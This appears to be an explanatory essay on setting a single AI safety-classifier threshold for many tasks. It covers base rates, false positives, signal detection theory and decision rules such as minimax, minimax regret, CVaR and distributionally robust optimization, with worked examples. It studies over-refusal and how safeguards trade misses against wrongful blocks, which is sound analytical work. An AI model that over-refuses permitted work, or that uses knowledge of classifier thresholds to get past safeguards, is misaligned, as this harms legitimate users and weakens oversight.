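# One safeguard for many tasks: how to combine risks when a single setting must serve them all

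## What it means for one safeguard to serve many tasks

In artificial intelligence (AI), a safeguard is a mechanism that blocks, redirects or limits what an AI system does, for example when a chatbot or coding assistant declines a request. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for any "technical measure or process designed to prevent AI systems from causing harm", which would include company procedures.

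Most such products rest on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that answers written requests. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests. Many also run a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that scores each request, or the answer as it is written, for danger. If the score passes a fixed value, called the threshold, the system withholds the answer or hands the request to a less capable model (a fallback). A trained refusal has no explicit threshold, but it behaves somewhat as if it had one. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's "refusal threshold" from how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests.

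The setting is the whole configuration: which safeguards run, what subjects they cover and where the thresholds lie. A developer often chooses one setting for an entire product. For example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs its automated checks on every user request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. People use such a product for thousands of different tasks, or kinds of work, such as debugging a program, interpreting a blood test or planning a vaccine experiment. The task mix is the share of traffic that each task makes up. Tasks differ in their base rate, which is the share of requests that are actually harmful. They also differ in how much damage follows when the system helps someone it shouldn't, and in how much a wrongful block harms a legitimate user. A single setting has to use the same threshold for virology and cookery, even though one that suits virology may be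 absurd for cookery.

### How a threshold turns scores into blocks

A classifier errs when it blocks a harmless request (a false positive) or lets a harmful one through (a miss). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks, and the miss rate is the share of harmful requests it lets through. A developer must know which requests were harmful to compute either rate, but not to compute the flag rate, which is the share of all requests the classifier blocks. That is probably why companies publish the flag rate more readily.

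Once developers have trained a classifier, its scores are fixed. Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, so a stricter threshold catches more harmful requests and also flags more harmless ones. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) states formally that the risk of a false alarm can only rise as the monitor's threshold gets stricter. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) shows the same tradeoff in experiments on a filter named Jev. Stricter thresholds left fewer harmful prompts answered and more legitimate ones refused, and the size of the tradeoff depended strongly on the set of prompts.

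Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study perception, separates how well a detector tells two things apart from how readily it raises the alarm. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *FA* the share of safe ones, and let *z* convert each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

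discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A higher d′ means the safeguard is better at separating safe requests from unsafe ones, and a lower c means it refuses more of both. Moving a threshold changes c but, under the theory's simplest assumptions, does not change d′.

### Poor discrimination, a misplaced threshold and a broad policy

Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a request that should have been answered. Users see much the same notice whatever the cause, and people who complain about "oversensitive filters" rarely distinguish between causes that need different fixes.

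One cause is poor discrimination between harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process. They trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Two of the models came to refuse over 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusals of harmless look-alikes also rose above 20%. The researchers measured how strongly training on one prompt affects the answer to another, and found that the models treated the two kinds as closely related throughout, so training on one kind also changed the answers to the other. Changing the threshold can't fix this, but a better classifier can. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a redesigned system cut refusals of harmless queries from 0.38%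 to 0.05% while resisting attacks better than its predecessor. Moving the old system's threshold could have improved one of these only by making the other worse.

Even a good classifier can have a different fault, a threshold in the wrong place. Developers set the threshold using a sample of traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set theirs to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. If the sample does not resemble later traffic, the threshold will be too high or too low. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts flagged 2.3 to 5.4 times that share once real users' prompts replaced curated ones. Instructions can also shift the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under eight families of system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer places before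 the user's words. The family of prompt explained far more of the variation in c than in d′ (partial η², a measure of explained variation, was 0.286 against 0.080), and every model refused more readily under "refuse" prompts than under "answer" prompts. Telling a model to be careful mostly moves its threshold and does little to improve its ability to recognize what it should be careful about.

The remaining cause is a broad policy, under which the developer deliberately blocks a whole subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. A classifier that enforces such a policy may be working perfectly when it blocks a student's question about cell division. That block counts as a correct detection if the test data are labeled according to the policy, but as a false positive if they are labeled according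 to actual danger. In the pages that follow, "false positive" has the danger-based meaning, which is the one that matters to the student.

Developers sometimes add a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that they deliberately block to miss fewer harmful ones, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes. From outside, a safety margin looks the same as a misplaced threshold. Whether the threshold is misplaced depends on how bad a miss would be, which can't be determined from statistics about the classifier.

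### The same filter on two tasks

For example, a filter with a miss rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% might serve two tasks. Harmful requests make up 1 in 10,000 on the first task and 1 in 100 on the second. The counts per million requests are as follows.

| Per million requests | 1 in 10,000 harmful | 1 in 100 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 10,000 |
| Harmful, blocked | 95 | 9,500 |
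| Harmful, let through | 5 | 500 |
| Harmless, blocked | about 5,000 | 4,950 |
| Flag rate | 0.51% | 1.4% |
| Share of blocks that are correct | about 2% | about 66% |

The filter is equally accurate in both columns and wrongly blocks about 5,000 people in each. But on the low-risk task it blocks about 53 harmless requests for every harmful one, and on the riskier task it blocks about one harmless request for every two harmful ones. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) drew attention to this effect in computer security. It gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that afflicts 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people so outnumber sick ones. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits an alarm system's usefulness far more than the detection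 rate does.

If the threshold is tightened until the filter misses only 0.5% of harmful requests, and its discriminability stays the same (d′ is about 4.2), the false-positive rate rises to 5%. On the riskier task, this stops 450 more harmful requests per million, with about 99 extra wrongful blocks for each one stopped. On the low-risk task, it stops between four and five more per million, with about 10,000 extra wrongful blocks for each. A developer who cared only about the riskier task might well tighten the threshold, but one who cared only about the low-risk task would leave it alone, unless a single miss there did roughly a hundred times as much damage as a miss on the riskier task. That exception matters because some of the rarest misuses are also the most serious.

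Pooling the traffic hides the difference. If the low-risk task makes up 99% of requests and the riskier one 1%, about half of all harmful requests come from that 1%. Yet the overall flag rate is 0.52%, almost exactly what it would be without the riskier task.

These proportions are plausible. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 1.7 million WildChat prompts and found 14,727 about digital security and privacy, a little under 1%. In a sample of 450 of those, 6.9% were harmful or offensive requests, such as asking for help with an attack. This figure is only a rough guide to the base rate, because they drew equal numbers from nine categories and had already removed conversations flagged as toxic.

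In one respect the example is too kind to the single setting. It holds the filter's error rates constant from task to task, and real ones vary:

- On the harmless side, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that, at one threshold, flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of the harder harmless ones.
- On the harmful side, *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports a classifier that caught 78.6% of harmful requests overall but 61.1% of those about chemical weapons, again at one threshold.
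- *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), which tests a detector on requests that combine text and images, found that most kinds of unsafe request stayed easy to separate from harmless ones over a range of thresholds, while one kind showed a much stronger trade-off.

People who do legitimate work close to a dangerous subject are therefore likely to bear more than their share of the false positives.

### The question, and three candidate answers

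For any one task, the expected loss per request under a given setting is

(base rate × miss rate × damage per miss) + ((1 − base rate) × false-positive rate × cost per wrongful block)

The base rate, the damage and the cost depend only on the task, while the miss rate and the false-positive rate also depend on the setting. Changing the setting therefore changes the loss on every task, usually lowering some losses and raising others. Since the developer can pick only one setting, the choice must rely on some rule, stated or not, for combining the losses into a single verdict.

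A developer could set the safeguard for the worst task, choosing the setting that minimizes the largest loss on any task. It could set the safeguard for typical traffic, choosing the setting with the lowest average loss when each task is weighted by its share of requests. Or it could use a weighted mix, in which dangerous tasks count for more than their share of traffic but no single task determines the setting.

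### What evidence can bear on the choice

Developers can use decision theory to work out which setting each rule selects for a given set of losses, and where a rule leads to results that few people would accept. But they have to estimate the losses by other means, and some estimates, such as the damage from an attack that has never happened, will remain guesses whatever rule they adopt.

Controlled experiments vary one thing and hold the rest fixed, so they can establish cause and effect. For example, they can show how training for the average affects the weakest task, or how a stricter instruction affects refusals. But their coverage is limited. For the refusal analysis, Gupta and Tanwisuth ran ten of their models on 850 requests each, but cost limited the three commercial models to between 28 and 30.

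Test sets of harmful and harmless prompts can measure error rates for each task, which is rarely possible in live systems. They are poor guides to how often a block will be correct in use, because their makers choose what share of the prompts is harmful. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), 99.4% of one small classifier's blocks were correct on a benchmark where about nine prompts in ten were harmful. With the same error rates and 1 harmful request in 100, about 16% of its blocks would be correct. A good score on one set of harmless prompts also doesn't guarantee a good score on another. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found that low false blocking on one benchmark did not carry over to legitimate requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. Testing for rare failures also requires a very large number of trials. *What AI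 Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who starts from even odds and treats releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times worse than a needless delay. The regulator would want at least 915 clean trials if the harm rate in question is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

Live traffic shows the task mix and the flag rate, which a laboratory can only assume. Misses are much harder to measure, because nobody has checked most of the requests that got through. Companies can have another model label a sample, but the base-rate problem then affects those labels too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when 1 item in 1,000 breaks a rule, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent items will produce about as many false detections as true ones.

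Case reports record what a developer chose, the reasons it gave and what it changed afterwards. They are the only evidence about the decision as companies face it, with a launch deadline and the threat of attack. Most come from the developer itself, and each describes one product with no comparison version under a different setting, so the loss under any other setting is unknown.

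## Decision rules for choosing one setting

Statisticians and economists developed most of the decision rules for combining losses in the twentieth century, for problems such as estimating a quantity from a sample or limiting the losses on a portfolio. Machine-learning researchers later adopted several of them for models that must work well on many kinds of data at once.

An invented example shows how much the rules' choices can differ. Suppose a developer can choose a loose, medium or strict setting for an assistant whose traffic is 90% coding, 9% general biology and 1% virology. The table gives the loss per 1,000 requests on each task, in arbitrary units that cover the harm from both misses and wrongful blocks. Stricter settings reduce the loss on virology, where most of it comes from misses, but increase it on coding and general biology, where most of it comes from wrongful blocks.

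| Setting | Coding (90%) | General biology (9%) | Virology (1%) | Average loss | Largest loss | Largest regret | Average over worst 10% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1 | 4 | 100 | 2.26 | 100 | 70 | 13.6 |
| Medium | 2 | 10 | 40 | 3.10 | 40 | 10 | 13.0 |
| Strict | 6 | 30 | 30 | 8.40 | 30 | 26 | 30.0 |

Each of the last four columns is for one rule, which selects the setting with the lowest number in that column. The average rule selects the loose setting, the worst-case rule selects the strict one, and minimax regret and the tail average both select the medium one. In the formulas below, pᵢ is task i's share of traffic and Lᵢ(s) is the loss on task i under setting s.

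### The average rule

The average rule selects the setting s that minimizes

Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(s)

For the loose setting, this is 0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 4 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.26. This is the lowest total, even though the loose setting's loss on virology is 2.5 times the medium setting's.

The simplest argument for the rule assumes that losses on different tasks can be measured on one scale, that a unit of loss matters equally wherever it falls, and that the developer knows the task mix. If all three assumptions hold, the total loss over many requests is the average loss multiplied by the number of requests, so a developer who wants the smallest total can choose by the average alone. Over 100,000 requests, the total loss is 226 units with the loose setting, 310 with the medium one and 840 with the strict one.

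Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, reaches the same rule by a different argument. He imagines someone choosing between two social systems, with an equal chance of taking each person's place in the one he chooses. If he maximizes his expected utility (the value he puts on each outcome, weighted by its probability), he will choose the system with the higher average utility. Applied to safeguards, this rule gives a unit of harm the same weight whether it falls on a blocked student or a victim of misuse. Harsanyi also appeals to a theorem of Bayesian decision theory that anyone whose choices satisfy a few consistency conditions must act as if they were maximizing expected utility under some set of probabilities. One such condition is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

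One objection is that the developer may not know the weights. When data come from several sources, people usually weight each source by its number of samples, as Lau and Liu (2022), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Wasserstein Barycenters*, point out, although the mix that they actually care about is often different. A developer who weights tasks by last month's traffic makes the same assumption. Suppose that virology's share v grows at coding's expense while general biology stays at 9%. The averages become

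loose: 1.27 + 99v
medium: 2.72 + 38v
strict: 8.16 + 24v

The medium setting overtakes the loose one when v reaches about 2.4%, and the strict setting overtakes the medium one only at about 38.9%. An ordinary error in estimating a share of 1% could therefore change the choice between loose and medium, but the average rule would not select the strict setting unless the product's traffic changed drastically. Errors in the size of the losses can also change the choice. With the original mix, the average rule selects the medium setting if the virology losses are really 2.4 times as large as in the table, and the strict one if they are 54 times as large. The size of the losses may be the more serious uncertainty, because any figure for the damage from a rare misuse is partly a guess.

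Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid choosing probabilities. He offers a choice between two free bets, one paying $100 if a candidate wins the next election and the other paying $100 if the candidate loses. Someone who takes the first bet is treating the chance of a win as at least one half, even if they never think about the number. Similarly, a developer who declines to estimate virology's share still picks a setting, and that setting is the best choice on average only for some values of the share.

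Another objection is that no common scale exists for adding a student's wasted afternoon to someone's poisoning. The philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) Harsanyi criticizes in his article, had similar doubts about comparing how well off different people are. Harsanyi answers that people make such comparisons constantly, for example when they decide which friend needs their time more, and that the comparisons can be rough without being meaningless. The objection also doesn't favor the rival rules, because to find the largest loss, a developer must still judge whether 40 on virology is worse than 30 on general biology, and these figures measure mostly different kinds of harm.

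### The worst-case rule

The worst-case rule, also called minimax, selects the setting that minimizes

maxᵢ Lᵢ(s)

The largest losses are 100, 40 and 30, so it selects the strict setting. The task shares don't appear in the formula at all.

The statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of decisions around this rule, in works such as *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945). According to Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Wald never argued for the rule and said only that it might appeal to some people. But one can reconstruct an argument from his view of probability. Wald thought probabilities were meaningless or unusable unless they rested on long-run frequencies. Someone who must act without usable probabilities can still seek a guarantee that holds whatever the truth is, and the worst-case rule gives the best such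 guarantee. In the example, the strict setting's loss never exceeds 30 per 1,000 requests under any task mix, while the loose setting's could reach 100.

This argument is weaker for safeguards than for Wald's own problems. In those problems, possible states of the world take the place of tasks, and the statistician doesn't know which state is the real one. A developer's tasks all occur every day, and the developer can measure each task's share. The developer still doesn't know how the mix will change or how large the losses are, and the assumption of ignorance is more realistic if attackers choose which task to bring.

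Rawls gave the worst-case rule a moral basis. He thought that people choosing their society's institutions behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position or talents, would use this rule. They would judge each arrangement by how it treats the worst-off person, which he called the difference principle. This reasoning applies less well to tasks, because a task's loss can combine harms to different people. A loss of 40 on virology, for example, includes harm to wrongly blocked researchers and to people who don't use the product. The person a setting hurts most may also have no connection to the task with the largest loss.

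The best-known objection to the worst-case rule is Harsanyi's. He argues that the rule makes behavior depend entirely on an unlikely event, without regard to how unlikely it is. Suppose someone in New York can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, but must fly to Chicago to take it. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Someone following the rule must therefore stay, however safe flying is and however much better the Chicago job is, and for the same reason could never cross a street.

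His medical example is closer to choosing a setting, because it concerns how to share out a benefit. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient gets the drug because he is worse off, although the other patient would gain far more. The three-task example has the same structure. Over 100,000 requests, moving from the medium to the strict setting reduces loss by 10 units on virology and increases it by 540 on coding and general biology. The worst-case rule would still require the move if it reduced virology loss by only a tenth of a unit, or if virology were one request in a billion.

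Rawls had several answers:

- Counterexamples may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere, which is probably true of every theory. Harsanyi accepts this for minor details, but not where the counterexample strikes at the theory's basic principle. He also grants that the worst-case rule is sometimes reasonable, though only, he says, where maximizing expected utility would give about as good a result.
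- Giving up one person's interests because others would gain more treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi finds this a forced reading of Kant's principle, and adds that giving absolute priority to someone's trivial need would treat everyone else as a means.
- A choice made by the worst-case rule is easier to justify to other people, including one's descendants. Harsanyi thinks the reverse: everyone except the worst-off person could complain that their interests had received too little weight.

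Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that neither Rawls nor Harsanyi made a technical mistake in decision theory. Rawls's model represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal point of view in which everyone's utility is added up. If Moehler is right, a developer can use decision theory to see the drawbacks of each rule, but choosing between them is partly a moral decision.

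### Least favorable mixes

Harsanyi also claims that a person who follows the worst-case rule behaves as if the worst possibility were certain or nearly so. In the example, with general biology at 9%, the strict setting has the lowest average only if virology makes up at least 38.9% of traffic. A developer who chooses that setting by the worst-case rule therefore behaves like one who follows the average rule and believes that virology is at least that common.

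There is a general result behind this, which is easiest to see as a game. The developer picks a setting, and an opponent who wants the loss to be as large as possible picks the task mix q. No weighted average can exceed its largest member, so the opponent can do no better than to put all the traffic on the worst task. Hence

minₛ maxᵢ Lᵢ(s) = minₛ max_q Σᵢ qᵢ Lᵢ(s)

*Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2024) rewrites the problem of minimizing the largest loss over several groups of data in this way. If the order is reversed, the opponent announces a mix first, and the developer responds with the setting that has the lowest average under it. A least favorable mix is one that makes this lowest average as high as possible.

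Moving second can only help the developer, so the value of the reversed game is never higher than that of the original. If both games have the same value V, the worst-case setting also minimizes the average loss under the least favorable mix. By definition, every setting has an average loss of at least V under that mix. The worst-case setting loses at most V on every task, so its average can't be more than V.

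In the example, both values are 30. If all traffic were virology, the lowest available loss would be 30, under the strict setting, whose largest loss on any task is also 30. All-virology traffic is therefore a least favorable mix, as is any mix of virology and up to one-third general biology, with no coding. Nguyen and colleagues define a duality gap for any setting and mix as the setting's loss under its own worst mix minus the lowest loss any setting could achieve under the given mix. A gap of zero proves that the setting is a worst-case choice and that the mix is least favorable. Savage uses the same idea in a puzzle about three coins, one of which differs in denomination from the other two. A player must guess the odd coin's denomination, pays 8 for a wrong guess, and can inspect one coin for a fee of 1. Most people would inspect a coin at random and guess that the odd coin has the other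 denomination, which gives an expected loss of 3⅔. Savage proves that no strategy has a better worst case by showing that every strategy loses at least 3⅔ on average when all six arrangements are equally likely.

The worst-case rule can select a setting that would not be best on average under any mix of tasks. One setting might have a risk of 0 on task A and 10 on task B, another 10 on A and 0 on B, and a third 9 on both. The worst-case rule selects the third because its highest risk is 9 rather than 10. Yet under any mix of the two tasks, one of the other settings has an average risk of 5 or less.

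John von Neumann's theorem on two-person games implies that equality does hold if there are finitely many settings and tasks and the developer may choose among settings at random. In the case just described, tossing a coin between the first two settings gives an expected loss of 5 on each task, which is less than 9. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, used the theory of such games to prove that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. But randomizing is awkward for a safeguard because the product would answer a request on one attempt and block it on the next, and users would soon learn to retry blocked requests.

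Equality also holds, under mild technical conditions, if the settings form a continuous range and the losses are convex, meaning that a setting halfway between two others has a loss on each task no greater than the average of their losses. Nguyen and colleagues assume this of the models they study. A filter's losses would be convex if it had the same error rates on every task and its miss rate fell by ever smaller steps as its false-positive rate rose. Real filters have different error rates on different tasks, so a developer can't assume convexity.

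### How the list of tasks changes the worst case

How the developer divides traffic into tasks can change the largest loss but not the average loss. If the developer counts general biology and virology as one task, life sciences, that task's loss under the loose setting is (9 × 4 + 1 × 100) / 10 = 13.6. The table shows which setting the worst-case rule then selects, with the same traffic and settings.

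| Division of traffic | Largest loss: loose | Largest loss: medium | Largest loss: strict | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, general biology, virology | 100 | 40 | 30 | Strict |
| Coding, life sciences | 13.6 | 13.0 | 30 | Medium |
| All traffic as one task | 2.26 | 3.10 | 8.40 | Loose |

Dividing tasks more finely can also favor a less strict setting. Suppose that questions about laboratory methods are 1% of traffic and the rest of general biology is 8%, and that under the strict setting the first group loses 110 and the second 20. The average for general biology is still 30. If both groups lose 10 under the medium setting, the largest loss across all tasks is now 110 under the strict setting and 40 under the medium one, so the worst-case rule switches to medium. Anyone who can redraw the list of tasks can therefore strongly influence the result.

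The same difficulty arises in machine learning. *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) warns that minimizing the worst group's loss can be overly pessimistic, for instance when an algorithm has defined the groups and a few of them are outliers. If no model can do well on one small, unusual group, the rule compares models almost entirely by their loss on that group, even when they differ a lot on the others.

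A defender of the worst-case rule can reply that there are reasons for some divisions between tasks. Virology and cell biology involve different dangers and different experts, and a developer could use such differences to fix the list of tasks before measuring any losses. That would prevent manipulation, but the developer would still have to decide whether vaccine design and virus transmission are one task or two, and the reasons for separating them are probably the same reasons that one of them seems to deserve extra protection.

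### Minimax regret

Regret is the part of a loss that a better choice of setting would have avoided. If Lᵢ* is the lowest loss on task i that any available setting achieves, minimax regret selects the setting that minimizes

maxᵢ [Lᵢ(s) − Lᵢ*]

The lowest losses in the example are 1 on coding, 4 on general biology and 30 on virology. On those tasks, the loose setting has regrets of 0, 0 and 70, the medium setting 1, 6 and 10, and the strict setting 5, 26 and 0. The medium setting is the best choice by this measure because its largest regret is 10, compared with 26 for the strict setting and 70 for the loose one.

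The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule as an interpretation of Wald's theory. He called the quantity "loss" because he thought "regret" was too emotional a word. The two rules coincide when, in every state of the world, some available choice has zero loss in Wald's sense, and Savage reports that Wald regarded such problems as typical. The rules diverge for safeguards if, as in the example, even the best setting for a dangerous task leaves a large loss of this kind.

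Savage argues for using regret with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one means a loss of 1 unit. Using it means a loss of 10 if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. A person who minimizes the largest raw loss must throw the ladder away, even after many tests suggest that it is sound, because an imperfect test always leaves some chance of a fall. Savage considers this absurd. Throwing away a sound ladder carries a regret of 2, so a person who minimizes the largest regret has a reason to run the tests and act on them. A developer who minimizes the largest raw loss could also disregard evidence that a looser filter is nearly always right.

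The case for minimax regret thus assumes that a setting should be judged only on losses that another setting could have avoided, and that the developer has no trustworthy weights. Savage imagines defending such a choice to a friend who is confident that something else is better. He can say that his choice will be worse than the best alternative by at most a certain amount, and the friend can't say the same. He finds this persuasive only if that amount is small and the friend's choice could go badly wrong in circumstances that aren't far-fetched. The example fits his description fairly well, since the medium setting can be worse than the best one by at most 10, and the loose setting by as much as 70.

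Minimax regret makes no use of relevant beliefs, even when people have them. In 1954, Savage considered an even-money bet that American cars would have abandoned the internal combustion engine by 1970. Under the rule, one would toss a coin to decide whether to bet, although anyone at the time would have thought it a bad bet.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised a different objection, that adding an option can change the choice among the old ones. Suppose the developer adds a lockdown setting, with losses of 10 on coding, 80 on general biology and 10 on virology. The lowest available loss on virology drops from 30 to 10, so every other setting's regret there rises by 20. The largest regrets are now 90 for loose, 30 for medium, 26 for strict and 76 for lockdown. The rule switches from medium to strict because of a setting that it doesn't select and that nobody may have meant to use. Savage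 compares this to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore buys a duck instead of a chicken. The average rule and the worst-case rule avoid this problem because adding an option doesn't change the other options' scores.

Savage replies that the objection would be fatal if the rule were meant to find the best option, but he offers the rule only as a "rule of thumb" for cases where nobody can say what is best. He adds that the behavior looks less strange if the rule represents a compromise within a group. For example, a banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well settle on duck after learning that goose was also available.

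In Savage's version for groups, the members share the same values but disagree about probabilities. Each member estimates the expected regret of every option, and the group adopts the option whose highest estimate is lowest. This may describe a company better than the version for one person does. Suppose the product team expects virology to be 1% of traffic and the safety team expects 10%. The product team's expected regrets are 0 for loose, 0.84 for medium and 6.14 for strict. The safety team's are 4.65, 0 and 4.04. The group therefore chooses medium, for which neither team's expected regret exceeds 0.84. But Savage calls the rule flagrantly undemocratic, because an opinion counts the same whether one member holds it or ninety-nine do, and someone must first decide which opinions are reasonable enough to count.

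Like the worst-case rule, minimax regret depends on the list of tasks. If general biology and virology become one task, the largest regrets are 0.6 for loose, 1 for medium and 17 for strict, so minimax regret selects loose. Savage later lost confidence in minimax rules, and his 1971 preface to the second edition lists them among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

### Capping the worst case

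A rule based only on the largest loss can reduce that loss slightly while making losses much larger in other cases. Savage gives an example due to Herman Rubin. A statistician wants to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads, and the penalty is the square of the error. The usual estimate is the observed share of heads. The minimax estimate shifts this slightly toward one half. After 100,000 tosses, the minimax estimate is better by 0.64% if the coin is exactly fair, which is the worst case for the usual estimate. It is worse once the true frequency of heads differs from one half by 0.04, and the disadvantage grows as the difference increases. Few people would choose the minimax estimate here unless they were already fairly sure that the coin was close to fair.

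Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise. Let V be the smallest achievable worst-case loss, and let ε be the amount by which the chooser is willing to exceed it. Their rule is to minimize

Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(s), subject to maxᵢ Lᵢ(s) ≤ V + ε

where the weights pᵢ are a guess based on previous experience. In the example, V is 30. If ε is less than 10, only the strict setting meets the cap. From 10 up to just under 70, the medium setting also meets it and has the lower average, so it wins. From 70 upward, the cap no longer excludes anything and the rule selects the loose setting, as the average rule would.

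The argument for the compromise is that experience, such as traffic logs, usually provides some weights, but not ones that anybody should trust fully. The developer uses them to choose among settings whose worst case is tolerable, so an error in the weights can't push the loss on any listed task above the cap. The rule still depends on which tasks are listed, and it gives no guidance on how large ε should be. Its supporters can answer that people can at least argue about ε directly. For example, moving from the strict to the medium setting raises the largest loss by 10 and lowers the average by 5.3, and a developer can ask whether that exchange is worth making.

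### The tail average

The tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of traffic. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev developed methods for minimizing it in finance, where investors want to limit the size of rare large losses. One way to write it is

Tα(s) = max_q Σᵢ qᵢ Lᵢ(s), where qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α and Σᵢ qᵢ = 1

An equivalent form, which is easier to compute with, is

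Tα(s) = min_η [η + (1/α) Σᵢ pᵢ max(Lᵢ(s) − η, 0)]

In the first form, an opponent may raise any task's weight to at most 1/α times its real share. With α = 10%, virology can make up at most 10% of the total weight and general biology at most 90%. Under the loose setting, these two tasks together make up the worst tenth of traffic, and the tail average is 13.6. For the other settings it is 13.0 and 30. These calculations assign every request its task's average loss. But a few requests may cause nearly all of a task's loss, in which case a tail average over individual requests would be higher.

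Finance also uses a simpler measure, value at risk, which gives only the loss at which the tail begins. For the loose setting at 10%, it is 1, because 90% of traffic has a loss of 1 or less. It would still be 1 if the loss on virology were a million, whereas the tail average depends on how large the losses in the tail are. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to losses that take discrete values, as they do with three tasks.

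If α is 100%, the tail average is the ordinary average. As α shrinks, the tail average approaches the largest loss. In the example, the rule selects the strict setting for any α below 1.5%, the medium one from there up to 16%, and the loose one above that. Since α decides the result, it is fair to ask how the developer should choose it. In this case the choice doesn't need to be precise, because the rule selects the medium setting over a tenfold range of α. With other losses the range could be much narrower.

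Unlike the worst-case rule, this rule needs no list of tasks if a developer measures loss request by request. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) explains why researchers use it when they don't know which group each example belongs to. The worst loss over any subset of size α is an upper bound on the worst group's loss, provided that α is close to the size of the smallest group. With α = 10%, the bound fails here because virology is only 1% of traffic. The loose setting's tail average is 13.6, but its loss on virology is 100.

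### Distributionally robust optimization

Most of these rules are special cases of a more general one. Distributionally robust optimization selects the setting that does best under the worst task mix within a stated set Q:

minₛ max_{q in Q} Σᵢ qᵢ Lᵢ(s)

Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, motivate this approach with a shop that has seen few periods of high demand but would lose a lot if it ran out of stock during one. The shop's records are a poor guide to how often such periods occur, so it plans for a range of possibilities around what it has seen.

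If Q contains only the observed mix, the result is the average rule. If Q contains every possible mix, the result is the worst-case rule. Machine-learning researchers call this rule group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, when the tasks are predefined groups of data. If Q contains every mix in which no task exceeds 1/α times its real share, the result is the tail average. Soma and colleagues treat several such versions with one formula. In one of them, the chooser minimizes the average loss of the k worst groups, with each group counted equally. With k = 2, the averages in the example are 52, 25 and 30, so the medium setting is best under this version. Soma and colleagues also allow weights that decline by rank, so that the worst group counts most.

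For safeguards, perhaps the most natural choice of Q is a range of plausible shares. Suppose the developer thinks that virology could be 1% to 5% of traffic, with coding's share falling to match. The worst mix for every setting in the example is then the one with 5% virology. The average losses there are 6.22, 4.62 and 9.36, and the medium setting has the lowest. The same would be true for any upper limit between 2.4% and 38.9%. The argument for the rule is that a developer usually knows something about the task mix but rarely knows it exactly, and a range expresses this better than a single estimate or none.

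The weak point is the choice of range, because a range that is too narrow leaves out the future mix and one that is too wide brings back the extreme caution of the worst-case rule. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which a misleading distribution is slightly closer to the estimate than the true one, by a standard measure of distance. Any range around the estimate that is wide enough to include the true distribution then includes the misleading one too, and the chooser has to guard against both. They avoid this in their example by measuring distance differently, so the shape of the range matters as well as its size. A developer with several years of logs can at least make the range cover past swings in task mix, though a more capable model may attract users who don't appear in those logs.

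## How attackers, severity and scale change the sum of risks

Every decision rule needs a loss for each task, and the easiest way for a developer to estimate one is to count errors in a sample of traffic. But a count gives every miss the same weight, reflects future misuse only if it falls where past traffic fell, and leaves out failures too rare to appear in the sample. Each of these gaps can change which setting looks best, even for a developer who only wants the lowest average loss.

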